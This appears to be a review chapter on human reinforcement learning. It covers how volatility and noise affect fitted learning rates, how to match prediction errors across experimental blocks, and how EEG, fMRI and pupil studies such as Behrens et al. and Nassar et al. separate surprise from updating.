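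Reweighting keeps all the trials. The experimenter could use the average of the two histograms, 50, 32.5 and 17.5, as a common target. Each large error then counts 1.75 times in the slow block and 0.7 times in the fast block. Unequal weights make averages noisier, so the two blocks are equivalent to about 93 and 95 equally weighted trials, which is still better than 80. But if the slow block had only one large error, the target would be 13, so that trial would count 13 times and a single odd response could decide the comparison. If the slow block had no large errors, reweighting could not produce the target number of them.

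In caliper matching, the experimenter pairs each trial in one block with a similar trial in the other and keeps the pair only if the two differ by no more than a set tolerance, called the caliper. Suppose the caliper is 5 points for both value and error in the first worked example, which has three all-or-nothing payouts. If each trial has to pair with the one in the same position, only the first pair is close enough to keep. If a trial may pair with any trial in the other block, trial 3 of the slow block (value 48, error +52) also fits trial 1 of the fast block, but that trial is already paired.

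All three methods have to match values and errors jointly, because matching them separately can leave the payouts different, as in the earlier example of graded payouts. Suppose that the slow block has 30 trials with a high value and a positive error, 30 with a low value and a negative error, and 20 of each mixed combination, and that the fast block has 20 of each of the first two combinations and 30 of each mixed one. If the experimenter reduces each combination to the smaller of its two counts, 20 in this case, each block keeps 80 of its 100 trials and the payouts match better.

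This problem arises in ordinary experiments. When payouts are independent and have a fixed average, a player who expects a lot tends to be disappointed, so her value and her prediction error on the same trial are negatively correlated. The correlation is −√(α/2), or −0.22 at a learning rate α of 0.1 and −0.50 at 0.5. Matching the histogram of values and the histogram of errors separately would not remove this difference.

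It is safest to select trials using quantities the experimenter observed. For a simple measure of how strongly an outcome swayed the next choice, Pulcu and Browning used only outcomes between 35 and 65, the range all their blocks shared, because more extreme outcomes have more influence and some blocks contained more of them. This removes the difference in range but doesn't match the prediction errors, since an outcome of 60 produces a positive error in a player who expected 40 and a negative error in one who expected 70.

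Errors from a fitted model are riskier, because a bad fit can make the blocks look matched when they aren't. Suppose the machine's payouts follow a bell curve with a fixed average and a standard deviation of 20, and the player's true learning rate is 0.1 in the slow block and 0.5 in the fast one. The experimenter finds no significant difference between the fitted rates and uses 0.3 for both blocks. Her fitted errors then have the same distribution in each block, because she computes them the same way from the same kind of payouts, so she discards no trials. But the true errors have an average size of 16.4 points in the slow block and 18.4 in the fast one. Pairing trials by fitted error doesn't help, because a fitted error of +40 corresponds on average to a true error of about +37 in the slow block and +42 in the fast one. Katahira and Toyama warn against treating a nonsignificant difference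 as a reason to use one rate for both blocks. A difference in learning rate can be too small to detect and still large enough to create a false difference in activation.

Fitting the learning rate accurately matters more when the average drifts. If the true rate is 0.5 and the fitted rate is 0.1, the fitted and true errors correlate at 0.92 when the average is fixed, but at 0.74 in the first of the two drifting fast blocks above. Stated predictions are therefore especially useful with drifting schedules.

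In brain imaging, trials that the experimenter leaves out of the comparison still affect the signal, because the blood-flow response to one trial overlaps with the response to the next. She has to keep those trials in the regression as separate events and compare only the selected trials. She should also choose the bins, weights or caliper before she looks at the activation.

### Testing whether the match is good enough

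Experimenters often compare the blocks with an ordinary significance test and declare a match if the difference is not significant. Silvetti, Seurinck and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity*, compared pupil size in stable, stable but very uncertain, and volatile conditions. They designed the conditions to have equal reward rates, partly by adding stable-condition trials in which both pictures came from the poorer set. The 24 players were rewarded on 59%, 59% and 63% of trials (p = 0.054), which Silvetti and colleagues treated as no difference.

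Silvetti and colleagues noticed that reward rates followed the same trend as pupil size, so they removed the part of pupil size that reward rate could predict and repeated the analysis. They describe the results as basically unchanged, but the difference between the volatile and uncertain conditions during choice, the comparison that best isolates volatility, fell from t = 2.64 to t = 1.92. They used a one-sided test for the lower value, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The mismatch in reward rates may therefore have contributed to the original result. Equal reward rates would still not have matched the prediction errors, which were largest on average in the uncertain condition in the group's earlier simulations.

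With few trials, blocks can easily differ without the difference being significant. If errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average size is 16, and with 60 trials per block, a single player's average error size can differ between two blocks by more than 4 points without reaching significance. For the neuron whose firing rate changes by half a spike per second per point, that is a difference of 2 spikes per second. Selecting trials makes the problem worse, because fewer trials mean larger p-values. Even deleting trials at random would eventually make the mismatch non-significant, though it does nothing to match the blocks.

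An equivalence test assumes a mismatch unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest mismatch she will accept. She then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the match only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With too few data, the interval is wide and the match fails. If Silvetti and colleagues had set a margin of 2 percentage points for reward rate, their difference of 4 points would have failed with any number of players.

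The margin should depend on how much a mismatch could change firing. Suppose the smallest difference in firing that matters is 1 spike per second. A mismatch of 2 points in mean error size could produce that whole difference, so a 2-point margin is too wide. A 1-point margin limits the effect to half of it. With 24 players and 300 trials per block, sampling alone makes the average difference uncertain by about ±0.3 points, and differences between players widen this somewhat. That is still precise enough to confirm a good match to within 1 point and to reject the fixed-average schedule, which has a mismatch of 2 points. For a single player with the same number of trials, the uncertainty is ±1.6 points, which is too large for a 1-point margin.

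If the experimenter set the payouts herself, they need no such test because she can calculate the difference exactly. Values and prediction errors need one for their averages, their spread and their correlation with each other. The interval should also include the uncertainty of the fit. Refitting the model to many resampled versions of each player's choices and recomputing the mismatch each time is one way to estimate this uncertainty, but it cannot reveal a mistake that every refit shares, such as a decay term missing from the model.

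## Does volatility move the fitted learning rate, and what else does it move?

Many experimenters have tried to speed up learning by making rewards more volatile, and on average it works. But volatility also changes the size and timing of prediction errors, and it may change how consistently people choose.

### Stable and volatile phases

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. Each rectangle showed the points it would earn if correct, so participants only had to learn how likely each colour was to be correct. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue had a 75% chance of being correct throughout. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour had an 80% chance of being correct, and the more likely colour switched every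 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants started with the stable phase and half with the volatile phase.

Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule to the later part of each phase, along with two parameters that turned the learned probability into a choice. One was the inverse temperature β. The other, γ, moved the probability toward or away from 0.5 before the model multiplied it by the points on offer. At γ = 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.65, so the player gives more weight to large prizes, which Behrens and colleagues call risk-prone behaviour. The fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91), whichever phase came first. They fitted all three parameters in each phase but reported this comparison only for the learning rate, so β or γ may have changed too.

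In a second experiment, they scanned 18 people over 60 stable and 60 volatile trials, with a swap every 20 trials in the volatile phase. The rise in learning rate was only a trend, probably because there were fewer trials. The evidence that volatility raised the learning rate therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, and the evidence about activation comes from the second.

Each phase lasted about 20 minutes, and the scanner signal drifts too much over that time for a simple comparison of average activity between phases. So Behrens and colleagues used a statistical model of an ideal learner to estimate the volatility on every trial, and looked for regions whose response to the outcome grew with that estimate. They found one in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Volatility had no significant effect while people were choosing or waiting. People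 with a larger cingulate effect had higher learning rates (r² = 0.27), but those rates were averaged over both phases. A correlation with each person's rise in learning rate between phases would have been more direct evidence.

### Which trial variables matched

Behrens and colleagues used the same random procedure to generate the points on offer in both phases. They also matched the apparent chance of reward. Because a player's expectation lags after each swap, they set the better colour's chance at 80% in the volatile phase and 75% in the stable phase.

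The experiment wasn't designed to match prediction errors, although the 80% figure helps. Suppose we count an outcome as 1 if blue is correct and 0 if it isn't. Once a delta-rule learner has settled, her errors in the stable phase average 0.375 in size at any constant learning rate. In the scanned volatile phase, they average about 0.39 if her learning rate is 0.25, but about 0.46 if it is 0.1. The average sizes are therefore close only for players who raise their learning rate in the volatile phase. Even for them, the timing differs, because large errors cluster after each swap.

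Behrens and colleagues controlled for the remaining differences by adding ten other variables to the regression, including the signed prediction error, its size, the reward received, the predicted value, reaction time and the recent variance of rewards. The effect of volatility barely changed. They also found it when they separately analysed rewarded trials, unrewarded trials, trials on which people switched colour and trials on which they didn't. This makes it unlikely that the cingulate was simply responding to more errors or more switching. But a regression removes only the part of the signal that varies linearly with the modelled errors, so a response to several large errors in a row might remain.

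Uncertainty is harder to separate from volatility, because volatility raises an ideal learner's learning rate by making the learner less sure of the current probability. Behrens and colleagues found that uncertainty alone explained the cingulate signal about as well as volatility alone. When they included both in the analysis, each explained part of the signal that the other didn't.

Meder, Kolling and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous representation of a spectrum of dynamically changing value estimates during decision making*, reanalysed 17 of the scans. They calculated the expected reward probabilities and prediction errors at 30 learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.99. For each voxel, a small cube of scanned tissue, they found the rate that best explained the signal. On this 30-step scale, the best-fitting rate was higher in the volatile phase than in the stable phase, by about five steps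 in the dorsal anterior cingulate and about four in the inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the brain. Volatility had no effect on average cingulate activity at the time of choice, so comparing those averages would not have revealed this difference.

Series calculated at neighbouring learning rates are very similar, so the best rate for a voxel may fit only slightly better than the others. The series also have different statistical properties in the two phases, which could shift the best-fitting rate even in a voxel that contains only noise. However, Meder and colleagues found no such shift in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the ventral striatum, where it should also have appeared if the schedule alone produced it.

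### Making only the wins or only the losses volatile

A volatile phase may also make people more alert or more tired. Pulcu and Browning (2017), in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, balanced such general effects by using two blocks that each had one volatile and one stable outcome. On every trial, a win of 15 pence and a loss of 15 pence were each assigned independently to one of two shapes. In one block of 80 trials, the location of the wins was volatile and that of the losses was stable. In the other block, the reverse was true.

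The 30 players adjusted their learning rates for wins and losses separately, learning faster from whichever outcome was volatile. The inverse temperature (β) didn't change detectably (F(1,28) = 0.01, p = 0.92). This is the clearest evidence so far that volatility can change the learning rate selectively, though β was tested only for a difference, not for equivalence. Because the two blocks had the same overall volatility, the experiment also can't show whether β would change if wins and losses became volatile together.

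Pulcu and Browning also measured pupil size, which tends to follow activity in the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that releases norepinephrine. Pupils widened more after a loss when losses were volatile, but volatility had no significant effect on the response to wins. Players whose pupil response to losses changed more also tended to change their loss learning rate more (r = 0.5), but the correlation for wins was close to zero (r = −0.08). Since the learning rate for wins had clearly risen, pupil size can't be a general measure of learning rate, at least in this task.

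### A stable condition with very uncertain outcomes

Silvetti and colleagues included a control for uncertainty. In their stable condition, one set of pictures led to a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In the stable but uncertain condition, both did so 60% of the time. In the volatile condition, the rates were 90% and 10%, and they swapped every 18 trials. Compared with the stable condition, the volatile condition raised the learning rate (t(23) = 2.49) but the uncertain condition did not (t(23) = −0.43), which suggests that unpredictable outcomes alone are not enough to speed up learning.

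This result has two problems. Silvetti and colleagues fixed the temperature parameter when they fitted the model, so a change in how consistently people chose could have appeared as a change in learning rate. The volatile condition was also the least noisy. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward is p(1 − p), which gives 0.21 in the stable condition, 0.24 in the uncertain one and 0.09 in the volatile one. Learning should be faster when noise is lower, just as it should when volatility is higher, so the rise in learning rate may be due to either.

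Pupils were wider during choice in the volatile condition than in the stable one, and people with a larger increase in pupil size also tended to show a larger rise in learning rate (r = 0.43). After the outcome, pupils appeared smaller in the volatile condition. Silvetti and colleagues attribute this to their baseline correction, because the pupils were already wide when the outcome came.

The control condition matters most for interpreting the anterior cingulate. In an earlier imaging study with similar conditions, Silvetti and colleagues found the strongest cingulate activity in the uncertain condition, not the volatile one. They concluded that the region responds to prediction errors and that the locus coeruleus estimates volatility from those errors. For a player who knows the current rates, errors average 0.48 in the uncertain condition, 0.42 in the stable one and 0.18 between swaps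 in the volatile one. A region whose activity follows average error size would therefore be most active in the uncertain condition.

This is hard to reconcile with Behrens and colleagues' finding that the effect of volatility remained after they controlled for error size. Meder and colleagues reanalyzed the same scans and found no evidence of a prediction-error signal in the dorsal anterior cingulate. Neither interpretation explains both data sets, and a design with only a stable and a volatile phase can't distinguish between them.

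### Why noise has to vary as well

Piray and Daw recommend crossing volatility with observation noise, so that each occurs at a high and a low level in every combination. They simulated such a design with drift variances of 0.5 and 1.5 and noise variances of 1 and 3. For a learner who knows these variances, the Kalman equations from the previous section give the following values:

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
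|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 0.5 | α = 0.50, Var(δ) = 2.0 | α = 0.33, Var(δ) = 4.5 |
| Drift variance 1.5 | α = 0.69, Var(δ) = 3.2 | α = 0.50, Var(δ) = 6.0 |

More volatility increases both the learning rate and the size of the prediction errors, whereas more noise increases the errors but lowers the learning rate. A brain region that tracks the learning rate should therefore become more active with volatility and less active with noise, while a region that tracks error size should become more active with both. Two cells of the design have the same learning rate, but the error variance is three times as large in one as in the other.

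Real players don't know the variances and have to work them out. Piray and Daw's model does this with a technique called particle filtering, which keeps many guesses at once. Each guess consists of a drift variance and a noise variance, together with the expectation and uncertainty that a learner would have if they were correct. On each trial, the model goes through these steps:

1. It changes the variances in each guess slightly, since the true ones may have changed.
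2. When the payout arrives, it gives more weight to the guesses that made this payout more probable.
3. It updates the expectation within each guess by the Kalman rule, using the learning rate that the guess implies.
4. It averages the expectations by weight. From time to time, it also replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones.

A simple example uses two guesses, with the variances of the first pair of drifting blocks in the previous section. The "noise" guess has a learning rate of 0.1 and the "change" guess has a learning rate of 0.5. Under both, errors are expected to have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each guess starts with an expectation of 50 and a weight of one half.

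Suppose the machine pays 80. The error is +30 under both guesses, and both made it equally probable, so the weights stay the same. The expectation rises to 53 under the noise guess and to 65 under the change guess. If the machine pays 80 again, the errors are +27 and +15. The error is smaller under the change guess, so its weight rises to 0.65, and a third payout of 80 raises it to 0.79. But if the payouts are 80, 20 and 80, the weight of the change guess falls to 0.24 after the second payout and 0.14 after the third. The weighted average of the two learning rates is then 0.16, compared with 0.41 after three payouts of 80. The first error was the same in both sequences, so the learner could tell noise from change only by the later payouts.

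The model also predicts that a learner who can't represent one of the two sources will mistake it for the other. If every guess has the same noise variance, the learner can only attribute extra scatter to drift, so noise raises its learning rate. If every guess has the same drift variance, the learner treats real change as noise, so change lowers its learning rate. Fang and Piray looked for these two reversed patterns in individual players.

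### What people do when both vary

Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people complete six blocks of 60 trials with different combinations of volatility and noise. People learned faster when volatility was high (F(1,696) = 22.2), but noise had no main effect (F(1,696) = 0.63, p = 0.43). But noise raised the learning rate when volatility was low, the opposite of what an ideal learner would do, and lowered it slightly but not significantly when volatility was high. Volatility had a clear effect only when noise was low.

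Pulcu and Browning's modelling suggests that the players noticed the noise but often mistook it for change. The researchers built an ideal learner for the task and made its estimates of volatility and noise coarser, in the extreme case classifying each only as high or low. The coarser model responded to volatility but showed no significant effect of noise, much like the players. A model that couldn't track changes in noise at all fitted the players' behaviour less well, because its learning rate rose strongly whenever noise increased.

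McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity and volatility*, found that the effect of volatility similarly depended on noise. Players looked for a coin under one of two cups in four blocks of 135 trials, with three or seven reversals per block and two levels of noise. Among 80 people, volatility raised the learning rates for both positive and negative outcomes, but only when noise was low. In a replication with 160 people, volatility raised only the learning rate for negative outcomes, again only when noise was low.

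Fang and Piray's results were much more regular. In their bird task, volatility raised the learning rate and noise lowered it. The effect of noise was about twice as large, and the two didn't interact. A second experiment, with 723 people, used binary outcomes. Players looked for treasure left by a sea lion, or avoided the side of a beach that a turtle had visited. Volatility again raised the learning rate and noise lowered it, for both gains and losses.

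The instructions may explain part of the difference. Fang and Piray told players that the animal could move and that wind or waves could displace what it left behind, so their players knew about two sources of surprise. The bird task also recorded stated predictions instead of choices. The binary results are weaker evidence than their large test statistics suggest, because Fang and Piray calculated those learning rates from a fitted model that infers volatility and noise, and part of the pattern may come from the model.

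Even so, their design avoids a problem with studies that vary only volatility. A learning rate can't normally exceed 1, so someone whose rate is already high in the stable block has little room to raise it in the volatile one and may seem insensitive to volatility. Blocks with high noise lower the learning rate, which leaves room for volatility to raise it.

The effect of noise on learning rate may also depend on who is in the sample. Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty, while N3 sleep attenuates it*, used a three-option task that crossed three noise levels with two reversal rates. In simulations, the learning rate that earned the most rose with volatility and fell with noise. But among the 50 participants, those with high trait anxiety learned faster from rewards as noise increased in the slowly changing blocks. At medium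 and high noise in those blocks, their learning rates were about 0.25 above the rates that earned the most. A sample with many anxious people might therefore show no average effect of noise, or even a reversed one.

If pupil size reflects how much people revise their beliefs, it should rise with volatility and fall with noise. Pulcu and Browning made this prediction for their 2025 experiment, citing earlier work in which pupils were smaller when outcomes were noisier. Noise makes prediction errors larger, so the earlier result suggests that pupil size doesn't simply follow the size of those errors.

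### Other behaviour that volatility changes

Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan also fitted an evidence-accumulation model to people's decisions. Evidence built up more slowly when reversals were more frequent and when outcomes were noisier. Part of this slowing is expected, because the learned values of the options are closer together after a reversal, which makes choices harder. Volatile blocks may therefore reintroduce the mismatch in choice difficulty described earlier for graded payouts.

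McCoy and Lawson's results show a similar problem with noise. When noise was high, people were less likely to repeat a choice after a win and more likely to switch after a loss. A lower learning rate should make people react less to both outcomes. The extra switching looks more like less consistent choice, which could come from a lower β or from learned values that are closer together.

Volatility also affects people's patience. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, had people learn the weekly prices of three farm products. The prices had the same observation noise but no, low or high volatility. Participants then named the lowest immediate price they would accept instead of waiting up to 18 weeks to sell at the market price. In three experiments with 158 people in total, participants discounted the later sale more steeply when the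 price was more volatile.

Their explanation is that a drifting price becomes less predictable the longer one waits. If time counts linearly and we ignore observation noise, a sale after t weeks is worth a fraction 1/(1 + mνt) of its expected price, where ν is the drift variance per week and m is the person's aversion to variance. With m = 0.01, a sale in 12 weeks is worth 89% of its expected price if ν = 1, but only 68% if ν = 4. The person's attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but an experimenter who fitted a discount rate to each product without modelling the risk would conclude that the person had become less patient.

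### One learning rate per block, or many?

So far, each block has had a single fitted learning rate. If the rate changes from trial to trial, the fitted value is only an average, and it may be higher in a volatile block simply because the block contains more trials with fast learning.

Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, measured these changes directly. They asked 96 people to keep adjusting a slider to show their current estimate while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. In one task, people estimated the position of a hidden person from where snowballs landed. In the other, they estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow circles. The person could move, and the wheel could be replaced, at any moment. The learning rate for each observation was the movement of the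 slider divided by the distance between the observation and the previous estimate.

When the hidden person moved, the learning rate jumped almost to 1 at the first snowball and then dropped quickly, since one snowball in an unexpected place is good evidence of a move. The learning rate rose more gradually in the wheel task, where a single yellow circle gives little information about the wheel, and it was still above its earlier level at the eighth observation after a change. In both tasks, the average course of the learning rate correlated at 0.99 with that of an ideal learner.

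Suppose a learner uses a rate of 0.9 on the first trial after a change, when her errors are three times as large as usual, and 0.2 on every other trial. Her average learning rate is 0.21 in a block of 60 trials with one change and 0.27 in a block of 60 with six changes. But if the experimenter fits the rate as the slope of her updates against her errors, large errors count for more, and the estimates are 0.29 and 0.55. The fitted rate almost doubles, although she follows the same rule in both blocks and uses the same rate on at least nine trials out of ten. A difference in activation between the blocks might come entirely from the six trials with large errors in the second block.

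Behrens and colleagues' behavioural data offer some support for changes in learning rate within a block. When the two options were within 5 points of each other in value, a model with one learning rate per person correctly predicted 69% of choices, and a model with one rate per phase predicted 73%. Their ideal learner, which adjusts its learning rate after every outcome, predicted 76%, even though it had no learning-rate parameters to fit.

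Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, go further and make the learning rate a function of the current prediction error. In their simplest version, for outcomes between 0 and 1, α = δ²/(4κ), where κ is constant for each person. If κ = 0.25, an error of 0.2 gives a learning rate of 0.04 and an error of 0.8 gives a rate of 0.64. They prefer a more flexible version:

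α = exp(−a(−log|δ|)^b)

Here a and b are fitted to each person's choices. When b is close to 0, the learning rate is the same for every error, as in the ordinary delta rule. Ikwunne and colleagues conclude from simulations, existing data sets and a new experiment that the learning rate varies nonlinearly with the size of the error.

If error size alone set the learning rate, a volatile block would raise the average rate only by producing more large errors. Two blocks with the same distribution of errors, such as the drifting schedules in the previous section, should then give the same average rate. A difference would mean people had also responded to something else, such as the order of the payouts. Drifting schedules also help because an ideal learner who knows the variances soon settles on a single learning rate.

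With sudden reversals, the experimenter can leave out the trials just after each change and check whether the learning rate and the activation still differ on the rest. This can discard a lot of data when people are learning probabilities. If Behrens and colleagues had dropped the first eight trials of each 20-trial run in their scanned volatile phase, they would have had 36 of its 60 trials left.

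## Can learning change while surprise or the reward schedule stays the same?

Volatile blocks usually produce more large prediction errors, so a brain signal that only tracks surprise can look like one that tracks the learning rate. Some experimenters try to avoid this problem by keeping surprising outcomes equally common in two blocks but changing whether people should learn from them. Others teach people to learn at different rates in two places, then give both places the same reward schedule.

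### Cannonballs that signal a change or nothing at all

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) had 39 people catch cannonballs with a shield. An invisible cannon stood at the centre of a circle, and before each shot the player moved the shield to where they expected the ball to land on the circle. In changepoint blocks, the cannon kept the same aim except on about 14% of trials, when it swung to a random new one. In oddball blocks, its aim drifted slightly after every shot, and about 14% of the balls landed at a random place unrelated to the aim. Sudden changes of aim and stray balls were therefore equally common. The player should move the shield to where the ball landed after a change of aim, but should ignore a stray ball.

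Nassar and colleagues explained the rules beforehand and let players practise with the cannon visible, so players didn't have to work out which kind of block they were in. Each player completed 240 trials in each kind of block with the cannon hidden. The shield also changed size at random, and players didn't see its size until 1.5 seconds after the ball landed. Until then they knew where the ball was but not whether they had caught it, so the brain's first response to the ball couldn't reflect success or failure.

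For each kind of block, Nassar and colleagues derived a nearly optimal learner. Its learning rate depends on the probability Ω that the latest ball came from a rare event, and on its relative uncertainty τ, the share of its uncertainty about the next ball that comes from not knowing the exact aim. The two rules are

α = τ + Ω − τΩ in changepoint blocks

α = τ − τΩ in oddball blocks

If Ω is 0, the learning rate is τ in both changepoint and oddball blocks. As Ω approaches 1, the learning rate rises to 1 in changepoint blocks and falls to 0 in oddball blocks. For example, suppose balls scatter around the aim with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, τ is 0.3 in both, and rare events occur on 14% of trials.

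| Prediction error | Ω | α, changepoint block | Shield moves | α, oddball block | Shield moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.04 | 0.33 | 6.5° | 0.29 | 5.8° |
| 60° | 0.39 | 0.57 | 34° | 0.18 | 11° |
| 90° | 0.97 | 0.98 | 88° | 0.01 | 0.8° |

An error of 90 degrees is equally surprising in both blocks, but the learner should move its estimate almost all the way to the new position in one block and hardly move it in the other. For small errors, the learner should update by nearly the same amount in both blocks.

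To find out whether people followed these rules, Nassar and colleagues regressed each movement of the shield on the prediction error before it. The slope of this regression is the learning rate, and they let it depend on the block, the surprise and several other variables:

movement = δ × (b₁ + b₂C + b₃S + b₄SC + …)

C is +1 in changepoint blocks and −1 in oddball blocks, and S is surprise, measured by the model's Ω. The basic slope b₁ was 0.58. Surprise had no consistent effect across the two kinds of block (b₃ = 0.03, p = 0.43), but its effect depended strongly on the block type (b₄ = 0.71, t(38) = 9.9). One more unit of surprise raised the learning rate by 0.03 + 0.71 = 0.74 in changepoint blocks and lowered it by 0.71 − 0.03 = 0.68 in oddball blocks. Apart from surprise, players learned only slightly faster in changepoint blocks (b₂ = 0.08), so fitting a single learning rate to each block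 would have hidden most of how they adjusted their learning.

Nassar and colleagues fitted the effect of surprise on learning separately in each kind of block, and found that it was significantly positive in changepoint blocks and significantly negative in oddball blocks. They did this after reviewers pointed out that an interaction could also occur if surprise increased learning in one kind of block and had no effect in the other.

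### What the P300 followed

While people played, Nassar and colleagues recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). They focused mainly on the P300, a positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after a noticeable event. Earlier studies had linked the P300 to both surprise and learning, but mostly in tasks where surprising outcomes also called for more learning.

The researchers compared each kind of rare event, changepoints and oddballs, with ordinary trials. They added the two differences to measure surprise, and subtracted the oddball difference from the changepoint difference to measure learning. The surprise contrast showed a positive voltage from 300 to 700 milliseconds after the ball landed, starting at the front of the head and moving back. Both kinds of rare event contributed to it. The learning contrast showed no signal that survived correction for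 the many electrodes and time points tested. The brain may still have such a signal, since EEG can miss activity that is weak, deep in the brain or inconsistently timed relative to the event.

On individual trials, a larger P300 predicted that players would move the shield by a larger fraction of the error in changepoint blocks and by a smaller fraction in oddball blocks. The average relationship across blocks was close to zero (−0.014, p = 0.14), but it differed clearly between the two block types (interaction 0.09, t(38) = 4.7). This difference was larger in players whose learning depended more on the meaning of surprise (r = 0.54).

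The oddball blocks rule out the possibility that the P300 encodes the learning rate. The changepoint blocks alone would have supported that interpretation, because larger P300s went with faster learning in those blocks. Nassar and colleagues propose that the P300 reflects surprise, and that a later process uses it to increase or decrease learning depending on the context.

It is less certain that the P300 helps predict learning beyond what behaviour already predicts. If surprise drives both the P300 and learning, the two will be related even if neither affects the other. Nassar and colleagues therefore added the learning predicted by their behavioural model to the regression. The P300 still predicted learning in opposite directions, most strongly at 318 milliseconds, but the coefficient was only 0.04. The first version of the study excluded 12 people with noisy recordings. When Nassar and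 colleagues varied this exclusion rule, the main result held under almost every version, but the result of the extra analysis appeared under only some. They then included everyone and replaced the extra analysis with one that examined short time windows separately.

### What the cannon task didn't match

The cannon's aim drifted only in oddball blocks, so ordinary trials also differed between the two kinds of block. Nassar and colleagues' settings imply that the drift variance was about a third of the scatter variance. With that ratio, and ignoring the stray balls, the Kalman equations imply that a player's learning rate should stay at about 0.43. In changepoint blocks, the aim stays still between changes, so a player can average all the balls since the last change. By the fifth ball from the new aim, her learning rate should be down to about 0.2. This difference on ordinary trials could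 make average activation differ between the two kinds of block. Nassar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing rare events with ordinary trials instead of block averages with each other. Letting the aim drift in both kinds of block would make the ordinary trials more similar.

The planned shield movements also differ. After a change of aim, the player prepares to move the shield a long way, while after a stray ball she leaves it almost where it is. Even if the learning contrast had revealed a signal, that signal might have reflected the planned movement rather than learning.

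In *Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response* (2016), d'Acremont and Bossaerts scanned 31 people using a more symmetrical design. A target jumped around a circle, and participants made a robot follow it. On each trial they set a slider between 0 and 1 to choose the fraction of the distance to the target that the robot would cover, so they reported their learning rate directly.

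The target's position was the sum of a hidden centre, which moved from trial to trial, and random scatter. In one condition, the centre moved in small steps with a standard deviation of 0.25 radians. The scatter was usually just as small, but on 15% of trials it came from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 2 radians, so the target sometimes jumped far away and then came back. In the other condition, d'Acremont and Bossaerts swapped the two distributions, so the large jumps moved the centre itself and the target stayed near its new position. Unexpected jumps were equally large and frequent in both conditions.

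However, the target's movements still had a standard deviation of 1.16 radians when jumps were temporary and 0.88 when they were permanent, because a temporary jump is followed by a large movement back. d'Acremont and Bossaerts argue that the return is predictable and so isn't a surprise, which is true for someone who has learned to expect it. By the Kalman equations, the best constant learning rates are about 0.27 for temporary jumps and 0.92 for permanent ones. With those rates, the prediction errors have standard deviations of 0.94 and 0.88 radians, which nearly match. But if a player always sends the robot all the way to the target, the prediction errors equal the target's movements, so the mismatch remains. Participants overreacted to temporary jumps at first, so their early errors were probably not matched.

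Both kinds of jump activated a wide network of regions involved in attention, and then a network involved in control. Only activity in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, differed between them. That difference might reflect how much people should learn, but the condition with temporary jumps was also harder. People reacted more slowly and controlled the robot less well in that condition, and the added difficulty could explain the difference without any learning-rate signal.

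### Telling people which surprises matter

O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, used colour to show people what each surprise meant for later trials. A later review, *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, describes the task. Participants looked at a central cross, and then a coloured dot appeared on a circle around it, usually close to where recent dots had appeared. If a dot appeared in an unexpected place, a new colour meant that future dots would appear near it, while grey meant that they would return to the old area.

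O'Reilly and colleagues measured surprise and updating separately. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is its Shannon information, −log₂p. The update is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new expectations, Σq log₂(q/p), where p is the old probability of each location and q the new one. Suppose someone expects the next dot in the upper right with probability 0.9 and in the lower right with probability 0.1, and it appears in the lower right. The surprise is 3.3 bits whatever the dot's colour. If the dot is grey, she keeps her old expectations and the update is 0 bits. If it has a new colour and she reverses the two probabilities, the update is 2.5 bits.

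Surprise was associated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, near the back of the brain, and updating with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and a neighbouring motor area. This supports the idea that the cingulate contributes to learning beyond its response to unexpected events. But a new colour looks different from grey and also tells the viewer that a new run of locations has begun. The cingulate may therefore respond to the sign that something has changed, whether or not it also responds to how much the viewer revises their expectations.

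The results of these studies don't agree well. Nassar and colleagues note that the dorsal anterior cingulate appeared to reflect updating in two studies, including the one by O'Reilly and colleagues, but surprise in the one by d'Acremont and Bossaerts. Part of the reason may be that a one-off event still requires some adjustment if nothing marks it as one. The viewer shouldn't change her prediction for the next ball, but she has to stop her old expectation from distorting where she sees this one. A grey dot that marks the event as a one-off makes this easier, so experiments with and without such a marker may engage different processes.

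*Neural and Behavioral Mechanisms of Surprise-Driven Model Updating*, a 2026 conference abstract by Uzun, Ruel and Eppinger, reports an EEG experiment in which 46 young adults completed two perceptually identical conditions. People were supposed to learn from surprising outcomes in the reversal condition but ignore them in the oddball condition. The P300 differed more between surprising and unsurprising outcomes in the reversal condition, where surprising outcomes also produced a positive voltage at the front of the head.

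Nassar and colleagues found no such difference between conditions, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Nassar and colleagues could have missed a modest difference because they corrected for multiple tests. People told to ignore surprising outcomes may also pay less attention to them, which would make the P300 smaller even if it had no link to the learning rate. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is too early to say how much this matters.

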